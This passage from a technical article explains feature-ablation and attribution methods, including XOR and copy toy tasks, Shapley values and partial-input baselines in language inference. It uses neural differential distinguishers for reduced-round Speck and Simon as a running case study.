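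They remedy this by replacing each omitted feature with a random value instead of a fixed one. If the random values fit the remaining features, the altered input looks like an ordinary one and gives no sign of which features are missing. Because such values are hard to generate, Ellinson and colleagues draw each feature's value from its overall distribution, as in permutation importance. They found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features, although a predictor could in principle learn to recognise unrealistic combinations.

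The accuracy ceiling A*(T) applies to a retrained network only if the altered input depends on nothing but T(x) and random numbers unrelated to x and its label. If the choice of what to remove depends on other parts of x, the pattern of gaps can carry information that T(x) lacks, and the network may exceed A*(T). Masking Speck pairs meets this condition if the experimenter masks both classes in the same way. If only the real pairs had blanked positions, a retrained network could score 100% by detecting the blanks.

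### Drops on familiar and shifted data

Retraining and realistic replacement both keep the test inputs close to the training data, so the resulting drop may not predict what would happen on different data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, compared the effect of one ablation on data similar to the training data and on shifted data. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to be properly nested. The shifted test data consisted of strings that are valid under the first rule but not the second.

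Li and colleagues ablated part of the network rather than its input. Transformers use attention to determine how much each earlier position in a string contributes to a calculation, and the ablation gave all those positions equal weight. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had substantial effects on the shifted strings, where some networks became more accurate at applying the nesting rule. Across the networks, the effects on familiar and shifted strings had a correlation of 0.24.

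Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the damage on familiar data but fail on shifted data. They did not test input ablations, where the correlation might differ. Still, a frozen image classifier that performs just as well on its usual test set without the background may depend on the background in photographs from another source. The experimenter would have to repeat the ablation on those photographs to find out.

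## Features that overlap or work only together

Features can repeat each other's information or be informative only in combination, so the drop in accuracy from removing a feature doesn't measure its share of the information a classifier uses. For example, if removing colour from an image classifier's input lowers accuracy by 20 points and removing texture lowers it by 5, colour doesn't necessarily supply four times as much information as texture. Three small tasks show exactly how overlap and combination affect these drops. Each has two input bits, a and b, and a label that is 0 or 1 equally often, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

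### Two bits that are useless alone

In the XOR task, a and b are independent fair bits and the label is a ⊕ b.

| a | b | Share of inputs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0 |

Whatever the value of a, the label is 1 half the time, so a classifier that receives only a can't beat 50%. The same goes for b. A classifier that receives both bits can score 100%. Removing either bit therefore lowers accuracy by 50 points, whether the network is frozen or retrained. These two drops add up to 100 points, but removing both bits at once lowers accuracy by only 50.

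Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) warn in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* against discarding features that score badly by themselves. In one of their examples, four clusters of points lie at the corners of a square and have XOR labels. The two classes overlap completely along either axis, but a nonlinear boundary in the plane separates them easily.

The problem also affects methods that search for useful features step by step. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, trained decision trees on ten random bits. The label was the parity of five of them (whether they contained an odd or even number of ones), so any four of the five were useless without the fifth. Trees trained on all ten bits had a test error of 50%. Starting with all ten bits and removing one at a time reduced the error to 0%. Starting with none and adding one at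 a time did not reduce it significantly, because no single bit helps by itself.

### Two copies of the label

In the copy task, a and b both equal the label, so the only inputs are 00 with label 0 and 11 with label 1. Either bit is enough for 100% accuracy, so retraining without one of them doesn't lower accuracy, but retraining without both lowers it by 50 percentage points.

The frozen drops depend on which rule the network learned. The table gives the percentage accuracy after the experimenter replaces one or both bits with random values.

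| Network | a randomised | b randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Answers with b | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Answers 1 only if a and b are both 1 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| Retrained on the altered inputs | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The three frozen networks all score 100% on intact inputs, and more data of the same kind could not distinguish them, because a and b are always equal. The network that answers with a depends entirely on that bit, yet a network retrained without a is just as accurate. So even when retraining without a feature causes no drop in accuracy, the original network may still have used that feature.

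A frozen drop of zero doesn't show that the network ignores a feature either. Suppose the input contains a third copy, c, and the network answers with the majority of the three bits. Randomising any one bit changes no answers, because the other two still form a majority. Randomising two bits lowers accuracy by 25 points, and randomising all three lowers it by 50.

### A mixture of the two patterns

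In the mixed task, a hidden coin flip decides whether each example follows the XOR pattern or the copy pattern.

| a | b | Share of inputs | Probability that the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 66.7% |

The best rule for both bits answers 0 for the input 00 and 1 for everything else. It is wrong only when the input is 11, and then a third of the time, so its accuracy is 87.5%. With one bit, the best rule answers with that bit and is right 75% of the time. Having one bit instead of none raises accuracy by 25 points, while removing one bit from the full input lowers it by only 12.5. The drops from removing each bit separately add up to 25 points, less than the 37.5 points gained from having both.

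Both measures are in common use. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, lists removing a single feature from the full set and adding a single feature to the empty set as separate ways to score that feature. Both take little compute because each needs only one reduced input per feature. In the XOR task, a bit scores 50 by removal and 0 by addition, and these scores are reversed in the copy task.

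### Shapley values

The credit a feature gets can also depend on the order in which a model uses its features. A decision tree for the XOR task tests one bit and then the other. The first test leaves accuracy at 50%, and the second raises it to 100%. XGBoost is a widely used program for building such trees. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) reports that XGBoost's built-in importance score gives all the weight to one of the two bits, although both have the same role in the task.

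Shapley values avoid this by averaging over every order. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For features, the experimenter adds them one at a time in some order, records how much each raises accuracy when it arrives, and averages the results over all possible orders. Removing features one at a time gives the same average, because each order of removal is an order of addition run backwards. With d features, the value of feature i is

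φᵢ = (1/d!) Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)],

where v is the accuracy with a given set of features, the sum runs over all d! orders, and B is the set of features that come before i in the order. For two features, this is the average of the gain from adding a feature to nothing and the drop from removing it from the full input:

φₐ = ½[v(a) − v(∅)] + ½[v(a, b) − v(b)]

Unlike drops, Shapley values always add up to the total gain over having no input. Features that contribute equally to every set get equal values, and a feature that never contributes gets zero. Calculating the values exactly requires the accuracy for all 2ᵈ sets of d features, which is more than a million sets when d is 20, so most methods sample or approximate.

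Shapley values can also reveal features that single removals and additions both miss. John and colleagues describe a task in which the label is a ⊕ b and another bit, c, is always the opposite of b. (Their version also has two irrelevant bits.) Removing b doesn't lower accuracy because c can replace it, and adding b to an empty set doesn't raise accuracy because b is useless without a. But b has a Shapley value of 8.3 points, because it raises accuracy by 50 points in one of the six orders in which the features can be added (a, then b, then c). The value of c is also 8.3 points, and that of a is 33.3. John and colleagues call a feature like b "weakly relevant", meaning that removing it lowers accuracy for some smaller set of features but not for the full set.

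The average does not show why a feature got its value. The results below are for the best classifier on each set of bits. Accuracies are in percent, and the other results are in percentage points.

| | XOR task | Copy task | Mixed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one bit | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Accuracy with both bits | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Gain from adding a bit to nothing | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Drop from removing a bit | 50 | 0 | 12.5 |
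| Shapley value of each bit | 25 | 25 | 18.75 |

Each bit has a Shapley value of 25 points in both the XOR task and the copy task, even though the XOR task requires both bits and either bit is enough for the copy task. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that Shapley values divide the effect of each interaction equally among the features involved, so they don't distinguish synergy (features that work together) from redundancy (features that share information). *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (2021) proposes splitting the values for each pair of features into synergy and redundancy components.

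A feature can get a substantial Shapley value even when the other features make it unnecessary. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which X₂ is X₁ plus random noise, X₃ is X₂ plus more noise, and the outcome is X₃ plus still more. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add no information about the outcome. But Shapley values average over every order in which the features can be added, and X₁ and X₂ can add information when they come before X₃. The values for X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so X₁ and X₂ together receive 39% of the credit.

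Zheng and Raskutti propose taking the minimum contribution over all orders instead of the average, which gives X₁ and X₂ zero. They prove that this identifies unnecessary features if a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. XOR violates this condition, because a adds nothing to the empty set but adds 50 points to b. The minimum is therefore zero for both bits, even though removing either would reduce accuracy to chance. For two features, the simplest remedy is to report the gain and the drop separately.

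### One ciphertext at a time

Speck ciphertext pairs resemble the XOR task. Either ciphertext alone gives chance accuracy, but Gohr's five-round network reaches 92.9% accuracy with both. Removing either one lowers accuracy by 42.9 points, and each has a Shapley value of half that, about 21.5 points.

Another way to divide the same 64 bits is into C and the difference C ⊕ C′. The difference alone allows 91.1% accuracy. With the network's 92.9% as the accuracy for the full input, removing the difference lowers accuracy by 42.9 points and removing C lowers it by 1.8. The Shapley values are 42.0 points for the difference and 0.9 for C. C consists of the same 32 bits as before, but its Shapley value falls from 21.5 points to 0.9 because the other feature now contains most of the usable information. A feature's share of the credit therefore depends on how the experimenter divides the input.

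Bao and colleagues found that, at six rounds, how much the XOR of one ciphertext's left word with the other's right word helped a network depended on the network's other inputs. A network that received only the XOR of all four ciphertext words reached 67.21% accuracy, and adding this word raised that only to 67.22%. Adding the same word to the full difference raised accuracy by about three and a half points, because combining the two gives the XOR of the two halves of one ciphertext.

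### Patterns that no partial input reveals

Language researchers often run retrained ablations as partial-input baselines, which are models trained and tested on only part of each example. A well-known case is SNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). A model can answer many of these examples from the hypothesis alone. Researchers came to call the examples that such a model gets wrong "hard", and to treat a baseline's failure as evidence that a dataset was free of easy shortcuts.

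Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two altered versions of SNLI to show that this inference fails. For one version, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model receives each hypothesis with all three labels, so it can't beat chance (33%). A model with the full input can score 100% by using the label in the premise.

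A premise-only model would discover that trick at once, so for the other version Feng and colleagues split the answer between the two sentences. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the combination determined the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
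| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it. This is the XOR task with three values instead of two. If the premise words A, C and E stand for 0, 1 and 2, and so do the hypothesis words B, D and F, the label depends only on the difference between the two numbers modulo 3. In the most extreme version, the dataset contains only these nine combinations, so both partial-input baselines score at chance, while a full-input model can score 100%.

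Feng and colleagues then looked for such patterns in the real dataset. A classifier based on the language model BERT scored 88.28% with the full input and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%. The hypothesis-only model had been wrong on 29.9% of the examples, and the 4.5-point gain is 15% of that, so they report that the extra noun solves 15% of the "hard" examples. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that the difference between two accuracies is a net figure, gains minus losses, so adding the noun may have corrected more than 15% of the errors while introducing new ones.

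In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only model answered "entailment", but when the noun "camera" was added to the input, the answer was "contradiction", which is correct. Feng and colleagues searched the training data for the examples most similar to this one in the model's internal representation. With the noun included, they found premises such as a boy smiling at the camera, paired with hypotheses about crying and labelled as contradictions. They call the pattern an artifact because the extra noun looks useless to a person. That judgement is debatable, since people in front of cameras do often smile. Either way, the hypothesis-only model had no access to this pattern.

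The noun recovers 4.5 of the 18.2 points between the hypothesis-only and full-input models, but this doesn't mean that it provides a quarter of the premise's contribution. The rest of the premise might make the noun unnecessary or more useful. The experiment also doesn't show that the full-input model uses the noun at all, because the 74.6% comes from a separately trained model.

Filtering a dataset with partial-input models has the same limitation. The wrong answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, were selected to fool a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. Feng and colleagues note that BERT still solved the dataset easily with the full input. But BERT was a much stronger model than those classifiers, so its success alone doesn't prove that it used a pattern missing from the partial inputs.

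If a reduced-input model succeeds, the reduced input is sufficient for that model's score. The full-input model may still reach its own score in a different way, and researchers don't always make this distinction. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of tests for datasets like SNLI, takes above-chance results to suggest that models learn to exploit the cues, while *Auditing Failure Attribution* holds that such results show only that a cue exists. The copy task supports the stricter interpretation, since a new network can score 100% from b even though the original used only a.

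The failure of a reduced-input model shows little about what the full-input model does. The reduced-input model's training may have missed a pattern, or the part of the input it received may be informative only alongside the rest. On the nine code-word combinations, a hypothesis-only model scores 33%, even though a perfect full-input model needs the hypothesis. The full-input model's accuracy falls from 100% to 33% if the experimenter randomises the hypothesis word in the test inputs.

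## Finding out what else the network uses

The masking test shows that Gohr's networks use more than the XOR difference, but not what else they use. An experimenter can narrow this down by training networks on several summaries that keep different parts of the input. Adding information to a summary cannot lower the best possible accuracy, and a rise shows that the added information is useful.

### Adding information in steps

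Bao and colleagues did this for six-round Speck. They controlled what each network could use by choosing which of the four ciphertext words share a random mask. Masking both left words with one random word and both right words with another preserves the difference. If C_L shares its mask with C′_R, and C_R with C′_L, the masking instead preserves the cross combinations C_L ⊕ C′_R and C_R ⊕ C′_L. Both arrangements preserve the XOR of all four words, because each mask occurs in it twice and so cancels. One network received only this XOR.

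| What the network can use | Bits | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of all four words | 16 | 67.21 |
| Both cross combinations | 32 | 67.22 |
| Both halves of the difference | 32 | 75.58 |
| The difference and C_L ⊕ C_R | 48 | 79.11 |
| The whole pair | 64 | 79.06 |

XORing the two halves of a Speck ciphertext gives the previous round's right word, rotated by two places. XORing all four words of a ciphertext pair therefore gives the difference between the two right words after round five. The full input beats guessing by 29 points. Those 16 bits provide 17 of them, and the rest of the ciphertext difference adds 8.4.

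These comparisons only make sense if one summary contains the other, which is hard to see when several masks overlap. Bao and colleagues checked this with linear algebra. They wrote each of the four words that a network receives as a list of seven zeros and ones, showing which of these it contains: two internal words from each text, the last round key and the two masks. XORing words means adding their lists modulo 2. They generated every combination of the four words and, because they treated the key and masks as random, discarded those that still contained any of them. They then compared the remaining combinations.

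For an unmasked pair, seven combinations survive. Three survive when the masks preserve the difference, and three when they preserve the cross combinations. Only the XOR of all four words is in both sets, so neither 32-bit summary contains the other. The 8.4-point gap between them therefore doesn't measure the benefit of adding information to the cross combinations.

The paper compares the 75.58% with an accuracy of 0.758 for the "5-round" difference table, but 0.758 is the six-round value. The paper's benchmarks give 75.84% at six rounds and 91.07% at five. The comparison is still fair because the network was also trained on six rounds.

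Bao and colleagues conclude that neither the cross combinations nor the XOR of a ciphertext's two halves is useful without the difference. Their experiments test this for the cross combinations, and it follows from the round function for the XOR of the two halves. C_L ⊕ C_R and C′_L ⊕ C′_R give the two right words after round five, and the fifth round key masks both. If that key is random, only the XOR of the two words is informative, which is the first row of the table.

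### What the extra word reveals

The useful addition, C_L ⊕ C_R, gives one of the two numbers that enter the last modular addition, x + y = z. Here x is the rotated left word, y is the right word, and α, β and γ are the XOR differences in x, y and z between the two texts. Anyone can compute y, β and γ from the ciphertexts, but the last round key hides x and z. α is also hidden, but some of its bits are predictable in real pairs.

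The difference table averages over all values of x and y, but whether input differences α and β produce γ depends on the carries, which y partly determines. Where the bits of α, β and γ at one position are not all equal, a single condition on the values there determines whether the next carry differs between the two texts. This condition holds half the time. If y determines whether it holds, a difference with average probability p has probability 2p when it holds and zero when it doesn't. In a random pair, the difference is independent of y, so its probability stays at about 2⁻³².

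Bao and colleagues work through a case that depends on two neighbouring bits of y. At position i−1, the bits of α, β and γ are 1, 1 and 0. At position i, they are 0, 1 and 0. Let cᵢ be the carry into position i.

1. At position i−1, x and y both flip between the texts but the sum bit doesn't, so the incoming carry is the same in both texts.
2. At position i, y flips but x and the sum bit don't, so the carry cᵢ must flip.
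3. The carry out of position i−1 is the majority of x, y and the incoming carry there. With x and y both flipping, it can flip only if they are equal, and then it equals them. So cᵢ = yᵢ₋₁.
4. At position i, y and the carry both flip. If they are equal, the outgoing carry equals them and flips too. If they differ, it equals x and stays the same.

The next carry therefore flips exactly when yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁. The difference bits at position i+1 show whether it flipped, so an observer can check whether those bits are consistent with y.

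As a three-bit example, let α = 001, β = 011 and x = 001. If y = 011, the two sums are 001 + 011 = 100 and 000 + 000 = 000, so γ = 100. If y = 001, the sums are 001 + 001 = 010 and 000 + 010 = 010, so γ = 000. Over all x and y, the probability that γ = 100 is ¼, but it is ½ when the two lowest bits of y are equal and zero when they differ.

To use such conditions, a classifier has to guess the relevant bits of α, which depend on the difference between the right words two rounds before the end. In five-round pairs, seven of the 16 bits of that difference take their more likely value over 90% of the time, but only two do in six-round pairs. The most predictable bit takes its more likely value 77% of the time in seven-round pairs and 54% in eight-round pairs.

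### Whether the network already uses the rule

Bao and colleagues turned these conditions into a rule. It looks up a pair's difference in the table, guesses α, and doubles the probability or sets it to zero wherever y determines whether a condition holds. They also built a slower classifier that adds up the contributions of all possible values of α instead of guessing one, weighting each by its probability given y and by the difference table for one round fewer. The accuracies are in percent.

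| Rounds | Difference table | Table with the rule | Network | Full calculation with y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.07 | 92.15 | 92.73 | 93.62 |
| 6 | 75.84 | 76.63 | 78.76 | 79.49 |
| 7 | 59.13 | 59.62 | 61.55 | 62.37 |
| 8 | 51.16 | 51.17 | 51.35 | 51.87 |

The rule closes about two-thirds of the gap between the table and the network at five rounds, but only a quarter at six and a fifth at seven. At eight rounds it has almost no effect, as expected when α is nearly unpredictable.

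Bao and colleagues then converted the network's scores to probabilities and applied the same rule to them. Accuracy did not change at four rounds and fell very slightly at five to seven. They infer that the network already uses this information and may use all of it.

The first part of that inference is reasonable. If the network ignored y, correct information about y should have helped the network, as it helped the table. Double counting would also cause a slight fall, since a doubling the network had already included would become a quadrupling. But the rule sometimes guesses α wrongly and then gives a real pair a probability of zero. Such mistakes harm an accurate classifier more than a crude one, so they could cancel a real gain.

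The last column shows that the network does not fully use y, because the full calculation is more accurate with the same ciphertexts at every number of rounds. Its accuracy is also close to the best possible for the whole pair, if the Markov assumption holds for the earlier rounds. Bao and colleagues found nearly the same accuracies for a classifier that undoes the last round under every possible key and averages the resulting probabilities. The two methods should agree, because trying every key takes x through all its values while y stays fixed.

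By this measure, Gohr's network captures about two-thirds of what the ciphertext values can add at five rounds, four-fifths at six, three-quarters at seven and only a quarter at eight. A better-trained network could therefore do better at eight rounds. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) improved on the accuracy of Gohr's network and extended the attack to nine rounds in *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*.

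An experimenter could test the network's use of y more directly by flipping the same bit in C_R and C′_R, which changes one bit of y and leaves the difference intact. If the network uses the condition on yᵢ and yᵢ₋₁, flipping either bit alone should sharply raise or lower its score on pairs where the condition applies. Flipping both should have little effect unless another condition involves those bits.

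There is also some evidence from inside the network. Benamira and colleagues found that the first layer mainly computes the XOR of each ciphertext's two halves, which is y rotated, and the difference between the left words. Zheng, Zhang and Wang (2024) also conclude that the networks learn the difference, as well as the XOR of the left and right words. They redesigned the input around these features and kept high accuracy with a sixteenth of the parameters. This shows that the features are enough for a small network, but not that the original network relies on them.

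The same explanation works for Gift, a cipher with 64-bit blocks that XORs its round key into only half of the state, leaving the other half exposed. Bao and colleagues combined the exposed values with a network trained on a quarter of a round less. The combination scored 90.08% at five rounds and 68.26% at six. Ordinary networks scored 90.01% and 68.02% on full pairs, but only 84.28% and 63.05% on differences. The explanation is less complete than the one for Speck because one of its components is a neural network.

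### Differences from earlier rounds

Benamira and colleagues repeated their test of single differences with differences from earlier rounds. They took the real pairs that the network had scored highest and used the saved keys to undo one or two rounds of encryption. They then generated new pairs with the 1,000 most common differences at that earlier round and encrypted them up to round five. For almost every difference, the network classified 99% to 100% of the new pairs as real, compared with about 75% when they had fixed the final difference.

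Much of this comes down to 12 bits. After three rounds, most real pairs have a difference of the form below, where an asterisk stands for either value:

10\*\*\*\*\*00\*\*\*\*\*00 in the left word, 10\*\*\*\*\*00\*\*\*\*\*10 in the right

Cryptanalysts call a partly specified difference like this a truncated difference. This one occurs in 87.9% of real pairs because carries spread to the left, which leaves some bits reliable for several rounds. The network classified 99.3% of the real pairs with this pattern as real. Since it accepted 90.4% of all real pairs, it must have accepted only about 27% of those without the pattern. A similar pattern after round four occurs in half of all real pairs, and the network accepted 99.996% of the pairs that had it.

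The network receives only the ciphertexts, however, so it has to infer the earlier difference, and it does so imperfectly. Only one random pair in 4,096 has the round-three pattern, so a classifier that could check for the pattern directly would reject almost every random pair. The network wrongly accepts 4.6% of them. Benamira and colleagues trained a new network to detect the pattern two rounds later, and it reached 96.57% accuracy. This shows that such a network can learn to recognise the pattern, but not that Gohr's network did.

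The choice of plaintext difference provides further evidence. The difference 0x2800/0010 leads to a five-round sequence of differences that is 16 times as probable as the best one from Gohr's difference, but a network trained with it reached only 75.85% accuracy. Benamira and colleagues attribute this to the earlier rounds, since Gohr's difference gives the highest probabilities after three and four rounds.

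The explanation is weaker at six rounds. Half of all real pairs have the corresponding pattern two rounds before the end, and the network accepts 99.4% of those pairs. They account for 49.6 percentage points of its 72.4% true positive rate, so nearly a third of the real pairs the network accepts remain unexplained.

These findings fit the explanation based on the last addition. The value y is useful because it helps determine which differences entered that addition, and the difference two rounds before the end makes α predictable.

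### Comparing individual answers

Benamira and colleagues used this idea to build a classifier without any machine learning:

1. Undo the last round of both ciphertexts under each of the 4,096 values of the relevant key bits.
2. Keep 26 of the 32 bits of each resulting difference and look up its frequency among ten million real pairs encrypted for one round fewer.
3. Average the results and answer "real" if the average is higher than for random pairs.

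This classifier scored 92.98% at five rounds, 78.79% at six and 60.28% at seven. Gohr's networks scored 92.9%, 78.8% and 61.6%, so the match is close at five and six rounds but not at seven.

Equal accuracy alone is weak evidence that two classifiers use the same information, because they could make different mistakes. One might misclassify real pairs with unusual differences, while the other misclassifies random pairs with common differences. Benamira and colleagues therefore compared the two classifiers' answers on 100,000 individual five-round pairs and found that they agreed on 97.6%.

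With two labels, two classifiers disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If both have 93% accuracy, they must agree on at least 86% of the inputs, and would agree on 87% if their errors were independent. The network and the hand-built classifier agree on 97.6%, which means that the hand-built classifier also misclassifies about 82% of the inputs that the network gets wrong. At six rounds, agreement was lower, at 94.98%, but more impressive, because independent errors would give only 67%. The two classifiers share about 88% of their errors there.

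Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because every good classifier will misclassify a real pair that looks like a typical random one. If a pair is real with probability η given its ciphertexts, choosing the less probable answer lowers expected accuracy on that pair by |2η − 1|. Both five-round classifiers are within a percentage point of the calculated maximum accuracy, so they can rarely choose the less probable answer unless η is close to ½. Any other classifier this close to the maximum would also agree with them on most pairs. Useful comparisons would be the network's agreement with the plain difference table and the agreement between two networks trained from different random starting weights.

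Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that two classifiers do the same computation. For example, a program that counts the ones in a bit string and checks whether the total is odd always gives the same answer as one that XORs all the bits together. The hand-built classifier and Gohr's network almost certainly do different computations. The hand-built classifier performs 8,192 one-round decryptions and as many table lookups for each pair. Gohr's network needs about 137,000 multiplications, and its roughly 100,000 parameters could not store a table built from ten million pairs in the same form.

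Benamira and colleagues also built an imitation that stays closer to the network's structure. They used the network to choose about 150 masks, each selecting 16 or 18 bits from the differences and the XORs of the ciphertext halves. For each mask, they tabulated the probability that a pair with given values of those bits is real, and they trained decision trees on these probabilities. At five rounds, the imitation was 92.3% accurate and agreed with a network on 97.5% of pairs. At six rounds, the figures were 77.9% and 93.1%.

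Agreement rates can also expose reporting errors. According to the paper, the five-round imitation accepts 95.5% of real pairs and rejects 89.1% of random ones, compared with 90.4% and 95.4% for the network. At those rates, the two would disagree on at least 5.7% of pairs, so they could not agree on the reported 97.5%. Swapping the imitation's two rates removes the contradiction, both here and at six rounds, so the paper probably lists them in the wrong order.

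### Which difference counts as known

The original question was whether the network uses more than the final XOR difference. It does, but the extra information may still concern differences, only from earlier rounds. Simon, Speck's companion cipher, makes the distinction especially clear. Its round is

l′ = ((l ⋘ 1) ∧ (l ⋘ 8)) ⊕ (l ⋘ 2) ⊕ r ⊕ k

r′ = l

where ∧ gives a 1 only if both bits are 1. The new right word r′ is simply the old left word l, so a ciphertext reveals everything that entered the last nonlinear step. Anyone can compute that step and XOR it out of the left word, which leaves r ⊕ k. XORing the results for the two texts cancels k. The ciphertexts therefore reveal the complete difference from one round earlier without the key.

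If the round keys are independent, they reveal nothing else of use. The last key masks r, and the key before it masks l, so the actual values are random whatever the difference is. The best possible accuracy on full pairs after n rounds is then exactly that of the difference table for n − 1 rounds. The slides for *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis* by Bao and colleagues report results consistent with this (accuracies in percent):

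| Rounds | Table for the final difference | Network on full pairs | Table for one round earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.28 | 81.50 | 84.65 |
| 9 | 56.83 | 65.15 | 66.28 |
| 10 | 52.03 | 56.10 | 56.83 |

At eight rounds, the network scores 15 points above the highest accuracy possible from the final difference alone, a much larger margin than on Speck. A network that received only the final difference scored 65.87%. However, the difference one round earlier is enough to account for the full network's result.

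This also resolves an apparent conflict with Gohr and colleagues, who show that for a class of ciphers the networks "can use differential features only". Bao and colleagues cite this result for Simon. The result fits if "differential features" includes differences that anyone can compute for the previous round. It would be false if the term meant only the final difference, because the eight-round network exceeds 66.28%, which it could not do using that difference alone.

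An experimenter could confirm this by using the difference one round earlier as the summary instead. To make a replacement, they would undo the last round of both ciphertexts with a key of zero, XOR the same random mask into both results and redo the round. With independent round keys, no classifier could distinguish the replacements from real pairs. Gohr's original mask, which preserves only the final difference, should give a strongly positive result for the same Simon network.

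Speck doesn't allow this substitution, because computing the earlier left-word difference requires the last round key. Bao and colleagues removed that key from the final round and found that a trained network was nearly as accurate as the table for one fewer round. In ordinary Speck, the network has to work with probabilities for the hidden difference. It uses more than the final difference, but the evidence suggests that it makes better use of differential cryptanalysis rather than exploiting a wholly new kind of weakness.

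### Patterns in the network's output

Fourier analysis describes a trained network's output without proposing a rule first. It writes the score f(C, C′) as a sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Let u and v be masks that select bits from C and C′, and let u · C be the XOR of the selected bits of C. The weight of each parity is

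f̂(u, v) = E[f(C, C′) × (−1)^(u·C ⊕ v·C′)],

averaged over uniformly random inputs. A large weight, positive or negative, means that the score depends strongly on that parity.

The hypothesis behind the masking test, that the network's score depends only on the difference, holds exactly when every parity with u ≠ v has a weight of zero. A parity with u = v equals u · (C ⊕ C′), so it depends only on the difference, whereas XORing the same random string into both ciphertexts makes any parity with u ≠ v random. The analysis also shows which parities with u ≠ v have nonzero weights.

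The condition from the last addition can be written as a parity of this kind. Because yᵢ ⊕ βᵢ is the second text's bit y′ᵢ, it becomes

αᵢ₊₁ ⊕ βᵢ₊₁ ⊕ γᵢ₊₁ ⊕ y′ᵢ ⊕ yᵢ₋₁ = 0

It uses bit i from one text and bit i−1 from the other, so u and v differ. If αᵢ₊₁ is predictable, the XOR of the remaining bits takes one value more often than the other in real pairs. The ciphertexts reveal all of these remaining bits.

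Hwang and colleagues rewrote a trained Speck network's strongest parities in such terms, which let them trace the parities to the last addition and explain their biases through conditions on the carries. This links the network to those conditions more directly than the failure of Bao's rule to improve the network's accuracy does. But a few strong parities may not account for all of that accuracy.

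Differential-linear cryptanalysis also uses parities of the difference. It fixes a plaintext difference and looks for biased XORs of output difference bits. Benamira and colleagues had suggested that the network might be learning this method. Bao and colleagues point out that the method cannot explain the network's advantage over the table, because those biases can be calculated from the table. Only parities that also include ciphertext values add information beyond the table.

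Peyrin and colleagues report that, for networks that receive only the difference, earlier Fourier-based work had already interpreted the learned features as classical differential-linear patterns. They used a known 18-round analysis of Speck128/128, which has 128-bit blocks, to test whether such patterns could help build attacks on more rounds. The analysis covers the middle eight rounds with one pattern and extends it by five rounds on each side. Their eight-round networks repeatedly found patterns with much stronger correlations over the middle rounds than the pattern cryptanalysts had chosen, but these new patterns gave considerably weaker correlations over all 18 rounds.

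The networks were trained only for accuracy at eight rounds, which gave no advantage to patterns that extend well. When Peyrin and colleagues changed the training to encourage patterns with few bits, the cryptanalysts' choice appeared among the first layer's candidates in 9 of 30 runs, but the networks' final answers still favoured patterns that were stronger over the eight rounds.

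## The same test on language, images and physics data

Researchers who work with text, photographs or particle collisions use substitutes for the difference table and the mask that made the Speck experiments possible, because they have neither.

### Hypothesis-only models and the premise

In natural language inference, T(x) is the hypothesis, and the experimenter removes the premise. Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It was correct on about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. Guessing would give about a third. Poliak and colleagues (2018) found in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* that single words can indicate the label. The people who wrote the hypotheses often used "no", "sleeping" and "cat" in contradictions. Stronger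 language models have since reached 61.7% on MNLI from the hypothesis alone, compared with 91.3% from both sentences.

Because of such results, researchers often dismissed the scores of full-input models as products of the same shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) therefore tested a full-input model directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don’t*. They built 600 examples with edited premises and checked whether a RoBERTa model could override the answer a hypothesis-only model gives by default. They conclude that models can learn to use the premise, even from data full of shortcuts.

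Editing premises by hand limits the size of the test. A later counterfactual test of attentiveness avoids this by drawing replacement premises from the dataset. The experimenter takes examples that the model labelled "entailment" or "contradiction", keeps each hypothesis, and swaps in the premise of another random example. Two unrelated sentences should be "neutral", and in a hand check of 50 swapped MNLI pairs, the model's original label was wrong for all of them. Attentiveness is the share of answers that change after the swap.

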